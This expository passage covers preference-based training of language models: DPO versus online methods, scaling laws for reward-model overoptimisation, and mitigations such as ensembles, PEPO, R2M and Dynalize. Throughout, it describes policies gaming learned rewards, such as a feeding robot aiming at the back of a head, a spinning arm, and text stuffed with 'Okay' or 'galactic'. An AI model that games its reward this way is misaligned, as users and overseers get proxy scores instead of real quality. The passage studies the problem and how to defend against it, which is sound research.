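With $\beta=0.1$, the best gaps are 4, 4.9 and 5 for the same three levels of agreement, so unanimous answers no longer cancel the penalty. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) places DPO and IPO in one family of methods that differ only in the function they apply to this gap.

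Separate reward models have the same weakness in principle, but researchers stop training them early or penalise large weights. This keeps the scores finite, so the KL penalty still limits how far the policy moves.

### Probability that goes elsewhere

DPO's loss depends on the gap between two responses' log-probabilities, which can widen while both responses become less likely. In the earlier example, A, B and C began at 20%, 30% and 50%, and one step on the logits lowered the loss to 0.313. Suppose training instead moved the probabilities to 10%, 3% and 87%, shifting probability from A and B to C, which nobody judged. The preferred response, A, is now half as likely as before, but B is a tenth as likely, so the predicted preference for A is 83% and the loss is only 0.182.

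With a separate logit for each response, this would not happen after a single comparison. In a neural network, all responses share the same parameters, and an update that lowers one response can lower similar ones and raise others. A separate reward model can also overrate C. But an online method samples C, and a person can then compare it with A. If A wins, the next update makes C less likely. Training on a fixed dataset never produces that comparison. (DPO can also overoptimise its implicit reward.)

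### Fresh comparisons

Ziegler and colleagues had already tested the value of new labels in 2019. They trained one policy using only labels for the original model's responses, and another using additional labels for its own responses, collected during training. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the policy with fresh labels 71% of the time, and the other policy's summaries were often inaccurate. For the style tasks, fresh labels made no difference. Both policies were trained with a reward model, so the gain on summaries came from the fresh labels, not from using a separate reward model.

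In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Tang and colleagues found that online training did clearly better than offline training, and that neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data was enough to explain the difference. Policies trained offline were better at telling which of two responses people would prefer, but worse at writing good responses. The gap remained with larger models and with other loss functions.

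One reply is to make DPO online. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of responses, a person or a program picks the better one, and the DPO loss updates the policy. This removes PPO but often requires a reward model again, because people cannot label new pairs fast enough. *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) presents a related method for both online and offline training. It adds a term for how well the best policy would do under the fitted reward. When people can label new responses, the term favours optimistic rewards, which encourages exploration. With a fixed dataset, the method reverses the term's sign, which gives a form of pessimism without measuring a language model's uncertainty.

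### Why a reward model can still help

The success of online methods is puzzling because a reward model that labels new responses adds no information about people's preferences beyond the comparisons it learned from. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved that one-stage and two-stage training give the same result under ideal conditions, when the policy and the reward model can represent equivalent sets of functions. They then tested several explanations for why the results differ in practice.

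The best-supported explanation is that judging an answer is often easier than producing one. A few rules are enough to check a completed sudoku, while filling one in takes much more work. If a simple function can score responses, a network can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then needs to search only the policies that are best under some simple reward function. DPO searches a much larger set, including policies that fit the labels but are not the best under any simple reward function.

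If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when producing an output is as easy as judging one. When Swamy and colleagues trained models to write two-word summaries, online training no longer helped. The explanation also fits the control results in the table, where learning a score first helped most methods, but nobody has tested it directly in that setting.

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) trains a value model on the comparisons in place of the usual reward model, then freezes it and uses it to guide the policy. This approach matched or beat standard methods on three tests of chatbot quality.

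### What developers use

Published recipes for language models tend to combine the approaches. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes several rounds of training. In each round, Meta trained the model to imitate good responses selected by a reward model, then trained it with DPO, mostly on recent comparisons between responses from the previous round's best models. The Allen Institute for AI trained the reasoning version of Olmo 3 (2025) on examples, then with DPO, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks, many of which have answers a program can check. The DPO stage takes little compute in both recipes.

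In control, the newest methods tend to learn a score first. PVO fits a reward model, and PAWS fits an advantage function. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* uses comparisons to find a reward function as a weighted sum of pre-learned features. All three avoid training a policy on the single-step rewards from an ordinary reward network, which are the part of the two-stage method that the comparisons support least.

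## Overoptimisation of learned rewards

A reward model can predict nearly all of people's answers correctly and still produce a bad policy. It is accurate for the kind of behaviour people compared, but training moves the policy towards whatever gets the highest score, including behaviour that the model scores too highly. Most of the changes are real improvements at first, but if training continues for long enough, the learned reward keeps rising while true performance falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and it happened to the Atari agents trained on frozen reward models in 2018.

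### Why the highest score is often a mistake

Suppose a language model writes five answers to the same question and a reward model scores them.

| Answer | True reward | Error | Predicted reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3.0 | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 2.0 | +0.2 | 2.2 |
| C | 1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| D | 1.0 | +2.0 | 3.0 |
| E | 0.5 | −1.4 | −0.9 |

The errors average zero, and the predicted rewards put 7 of the 10 pairs in the right order, which is about as accurate as many real reward models for text. But D has the highest predicted reward and is worse than the average answer. An answer can rank first because it is good or because the model overestimates its reward, so the highest predicted reward is usually too high even when the predictions are right on average.

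Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out how much of the predicted gain is real in a simple case. If true rewards and errors are independent, normally distributed and average zero, an answer with a predicted reward of $\hat r$ has an expected true reward of

$$\hat r\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

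If both variances are 1, half of the predicted gain is real. Among 100 answers, the one with the highest predicted reward then has a predicted reward of about 3.5 and a true reward of about 1.8. Choosing from more answers still increases the true reward.

The true reward falls only if some errors are much more extreme. Suppose one in 1,000 answers is useless but contains a phrase that earns it 10 points from the reward model. The chance that a set includes at least one such answer is about 1% for 10 answers, 63% for 1,000, and almost 100% for 10,000. As the sets get larger, the true reward of the top-scoring answer therefore rises at first and then collapses. A test on randomly chosen pairs would hardly reveal the problem, because only about 0.2% of the pairs would include such an answer.

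### Measuring the rise and fall

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured overoptimisation using human judgements. They trained a reward model on comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, then used it to train several policies with KL penalties of different strengths. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Policies that stayed fairly close to the original model improved, but with weaker penalties, labellers liked the summaries less even though the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually, the reward model's predictions were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

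ROUGE, an older automatic score, measures how much of a summary's wording also appears in a human-written one. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than when they used a reward model to choose. The learned reward was very useful when optimised moderately. Even after a correction for length, labellers preferred the largest final policy's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

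Measuring the whole curve precisely would take a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it for InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response always marked as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of these labels, optimised responses against the smaller models, and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

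They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other, called best-of-$n$, leaves the policy as it is, generates $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

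Both start at zero for the original policy. A larger $\alpha$ means that optimisation brings more real improvement, and a larger $\beta$ means that errors in the reward model cancel that improvement sooner. The values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and are not comparable between the two methods.

For best-of-$n$, the KL divergence is $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$. If $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the curve peaks where $1-0.5d=0$. This gives $d=2$ and a KL divergence of 4, which best-of-$n$ reaches with about 150 responses.

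| Responses per prompt | KL divergence | $d$ | True reward |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, 10 responses are enough for 83% of the possible gain. The gain falls slowly past the peak because $d$ grows very slowly with $n$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, then tested it with up to 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

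The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, so a modest improvement in the reward model can move the peak to a much larger $d$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the peak is at $d=2.7$, where the true reward is 1.4. Halving $\beta$ moves the peak to $d=20$ and raises the true reward there to 5.0. In the experiments, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the reward model, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as the model grew.

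More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, probably because it started out better, and its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's. Gao and colleagues tried only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence that stronger policies don't exploit reward models more.

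The widely used KL penalty made training settle at a smaller KL divergence, but it did not raise the gold reward at any given divergence. Its effect on the gold reward was therefore much like that of stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with best-of-$n$. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy for the same improvement, because some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward. When the researchers plotted gold reward against predicted reward, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

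The gold model's labels are perfectly consistent, and the experiments count whatever it scores highly as good. They therefore couldn't measure the further overoptimisation that results if people choose answers that look correct but aren't, and a model is trained on those choices.

### How far the data can take a policy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed a rule for the best improvement that a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the original policy is at most

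$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

Both the allowed divergence and the amount of data limit how much a policy can improve. Moving by a KL divergence of $K$ is roughly like picking the best of $e^K$ responses, and the best of that many normal draws is at most about $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations above average. But $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, and the labels contain no information about any others. Even someone who knew the exact reward of every compared response could do no better than pick the best relevant one.

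Suppose $p$ is 1%. With 3,000 comparisons, a policy can gain at most 2.9 standard deviations. With 300,000, it can gain at most 4.2, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by less than half. Allowing a KL divergence above about 8.7 also brings no benefit with 300,000 comparisons, because beyond that point the policy can only follow the reward model's errors.

Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest gold reward that best-of-$n$ reached with each dataset, using up to 8,192 responses per prompt. For the smallest reward model, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this highest reward, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$.

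This is convincing evidence that the benefit of more data grows very slowly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation for the same model, which is practically as good. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, $\log M$ fitted the smallest model slightly better, while $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted the larger reward models better by small margins.

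The formula also doesn't replace Gao's curves, because it gives an upper limit on the result and doesn't describe what happens when training goes too far. Aouad and colleagues tested it only by selecting or reweighting responses that a fixed model had already generated, without using human labels or training a policy.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Methods such as DPO don't train a separate reward model, but they have the same problem. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained language models of three sizes on comparisons of Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a different loss function), and tried seven strengths of the KL penalty with each. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against those in the dataset.

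With all three methods, quality rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference policy. Under weak penalties, many runs peaked after a quarter of the first pass through the data. IPO was less affected than the others, as expected from its finite target for the gap between two responses. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, overoptimised almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, showed little or no decline under IPO.

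Gao's curve for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, but a simple quadratic in $d$ fitted them about as well. The results therefore confirm the rise and fall but don't show that the curve's logarithmic term is correct.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested all three methods in a small artificial environment with one comparison between two sequences of actions. All three, not just DPO, reduced the probability of both sequences and moved much of it to sequences that were not in the data.

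In the summary experiments, smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. An existing correction for length changed the relationship between KL divergence and quality but did not stop overoptimisation, so training also exploited other features.

### Why accuracy on held-out comparisons is not enough

A natural safeguard is to test the reward model on comparisons it hasn't seen. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two reward models with the same loss on these comparisons withstand optimisation equally well, but all their reward models had the same design and learned from the same kind of data. For DPO-type models of the same size, however, the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had no clear connection with the quality of the summaries.

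The clearest counterexamples come from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on 52,326 synthetic comparisons for each of three tasks. They then trained policies on the learned rewards and compared them with policies trained on the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
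|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one. Poor reinforcement learning therefore did not cause the failures, since the policies had learned behaviour that earned a high learned reward.

In the feeding task, the robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Let $x$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative numbers for positions behind it. A simplified version of the true reward is $-|x|$, but nearly all the recorded attempts approached from the front, where $-x$ gives the same values. The network learned something like $-x$. At $x=-20$, behind the person's head, the true reward is −20, but the learned reward is +20, which is higher than the 0 it gives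 at the mouth. The trained robot therefore moved the spoon towards the back of the head.

The reaching arm learned to fold up and spin. Its joint speeds were irrelevant to the task, but high speed was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, so the reward model learned to reward speed. This did little harm at ordinary speeds, but the policy could earn a large learned reward by spinning very fast. Removing the irrelevant measurements from the reward model's input greatly improved the policy. This did not solve the feeding problem, because the spoon's position is relevant to that task and the reward model had learned the wrong rule for using it.

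Errors in the labels made the policies worse without a matching fall in held-out accuracy. Some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than models with 98.5% accuracy trained on less data. Compared with rewards learned from perfect labels, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the true reward on the original data but further from it on the states that the trained policies visited.

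Missing information also caused failures. When the reward model could not observe the food, the robot moved the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without observing the food. A designer could therefore leave out information that the policy does not need without realising that the reward model needs it.

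Tien and colleagues collected all the labels in these experiments before training the policies, so the results are strong evidence against relying on one batch of comparisons but weaker evidence against continuing to collect feedback during training.

A reward model with a low average error can also lead to a policy that performs very badly. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and one recorded step in 10,000 shows a useless action with a true reward of 0. If the model gives that action a reward of 1 and is right about everything else, its average error is only 0.0001. But if the agent can repeat the action forever, the best policy under the learned reward may earn no true reward. Fluri and colleagues have proved this more generally.

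Held-out accuracy would also have poorly predicted the failures that McKinney and colleagues found when they trained new agents on finished reward models, because clips from a skilled agent hardly test whether a reward model can be used to train an agent from scratch.

A more direct test is to have people judge the trained policy's behaviour, as Stiennon and colleagues did. About 400 comparisons with a fixed set of alternatives measure a policy's win rate to within 5 percentage points. Repeating this at several stages of training would reveal a large decline but could miss a small one.

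### Trusting only what several models agree on

One remedy is to train an ensemble of reward models and use a cautious summary of their scores, such as the lowest. If three models give an answer scores of 9, 2 and 1, the first score is probably too high, and using the lowest removes the incentive to exploit that error. An answer with scores of 5, 4 and 4 then ranks higher. This method applies pessimism to the reward model's uncertainty.

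Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation. That year, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem. An ensemble offers no protection against a mistake that all its members share, and Gleave and Irving had already found that reward models which start from the same pretrained language model tend to make similar mistakes. If all three models in an ensemble overrate long answers, they might score a long answer 9, 8 and 8, and even the lowest score would be too high.

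Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to DPO in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains one policy on each, with a slightly more cautious version of the DPO loss. Leaving aside a correction that puts the policies on the same scale, PEPO then gives each response the lowest probability that any policy gives it, and rescales these probabilities to add up to 1.

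| Response | First policy | Second policy | Lowest | After rescaling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 50% | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| B | 10% | 45% | 10% | 15% |
| C | 40% | 5% | 5% | 8% |

Response C is common under the first policy but becomes rare because the second policy's data did not support it. Averaging the two policies would have left it at 22.5%.

Rescaling the probabilities directly would require listing every possible response, which is infeasible. PEPO instead draws a response from one policy and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest probability any policy gives it, divided by the probability the chosen policy gives it. In the example, when PEPO draws from the first policy, it always keeps A and B but keeps C only one time in eight. It draws again after each rejection, so sampling takes longer when the policies disagree more.

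Barla and colleagues proved that PEPO needs only enough data to cover one good policy, whereas the guarantees for ordinary DPO require data that covers every possible policy. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had similar guarantees, but they required knowing how the responses in the dataset were generated, which developers often don't know, for example when the responses come from another company's model. But the proof for PEPO covers only problems small enough to store a separate probability for every prompt and response, and the amount of data it requires grows with the number of both.

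In experiments with language models of 7 to 34 billion parameters, a language model judged the answers. DPO's win rate against the starting model rose during the first few passes through the data and then dropped considerably. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss did not select the best version. PEPO's win rate, with two or three policies depending on the model, rose and then stayed roughly level. It peaked at 76% on a Llama model and 87% on a Mistral model, compared with 71% and 83% for the better of two earlier pessimistic methods.

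Adding more policies to PEPO eventually made the results worse because each policy had less data. Running several policies also makes generating answers slower. To save time, the main experiments combined the policies one token at a time instead of using the exact sampling procedure from the proof. PEPO also doesn't produce a single network, so a developer can't easily train the result further.

### Asking people again

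Fresh comparisons address the cause of overoptimisation more directly, because they provide labels for the behaviour that the policy has moved to. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers the same total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the final reward is

$$R=k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)+\beta d\log k$$

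With $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0.5$ and $d=2.7$, one round gives a reward of 1.4 and four rounds give 3.2. This is a projection rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that distances add up across rounds. It can't hold for very large $k$, since the reward would grow without limit.

Experiments with human labellers provide less precise evidence for the same conclusion. Labellers preferred Ziegler and colleagues' Reddit summaries when the policy had trained with fresh labels, and continuing feedback corrected several of the Atari agents. Feedback can also be collected in batches instead of continuously. Stiennon and colleagues alternated between collecting large batches of labels and retraining, which gave them time to train the labellers and check their work, after an earlier project had produced summaries that its labellers liked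 but its researchers did not. The batches have to be frequent enough for labellers to catch new behaviour before the policy has learned to depend on it.

### Changing the reward without new human labels

New human labels are expensive, so two teams tried to update the reward during training without them. Neither team had people judge the final results.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduced R2M, a method that gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers inside the policy's network as it processes an answer. R2M starts with an ordinary pretrained reward model. After each policy update, it takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt and trains a small part of the reward model to widen the gap between their scores. The rest of the reward model stays fixed, so the method adds little computation.

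R2M raised a Llama model's win rate on a chatbot test from 30% to 38%, and a smaller model's win rate on summaries from 75% to 82%. Retraining only the reward model's final layer on its own scores gave a win rate of 32% on the chatbot test. Replacing the hidden states with random noise reduced the win rate to 26%, so the hidden states appear to contain useful information.

It is less clear that R2M prevents overoptimisation. Its training pairs come from the reward model's own scores, so if the model gives a useless phrase a high score, the new pairs will strengthen the mistake. Huang and colleagues point out that the policy could move further from its starting point while still doing well on the tests. But they plotted the learned reward against KL divergence, and the learned reward also rises when a policy is overoptimising. Judging quality at many points in a long run would be a better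 test.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tracked quality over longer runs. They trained a language model to reply as a counsellor, using a reward model based on clinical psychologists' preferences, and to write short stories, using one based on readers' preferences. In both tasks, the learned reward kept rising, but scores on a separate benchmark rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

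Dynalize looks for bad habits while the policy is training. Every five steps, a language model reads 32 recent responses and their scores, and can add to a list one new habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second language model checks every later response for the habits on the list, and each one it finds reduces the reward by 0.5. The program removes a habit from the list once it no longer appears in responses.

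On the counselling benchmark, the score peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37 when training used the reward model alone. With Dynalize, it peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. For stories, the final score was 60.5 with Dynalize and 54.8 without it. The language model that described the habits in counselling was also the judge for the main counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize, but the improvement was similar with a different judge.

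The researchers then tested whether repairing the counselling reward model would be enough to prevent overoptimisation. They used responses from training to build about 15,000 pairs in which the better response avoided the habits that Dynalize had found, and added these to the original 30,000 or so. The new reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% before. A policy trained on it without penalties overoptimised again, and Dynalize found mostly different habits, so correcting one batch of known mistakes had not protected the policy from undiscovered ones.

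Dynalize can penalise a habit only after it has appeared in the responses, and only if a language model labels it as bad. Language models also judged the responses in both benchmarks. If the policy picks up a habit that annoys people but that language models don't mark down, Dynalize may never penalise it and the benchmark scores may not fall.
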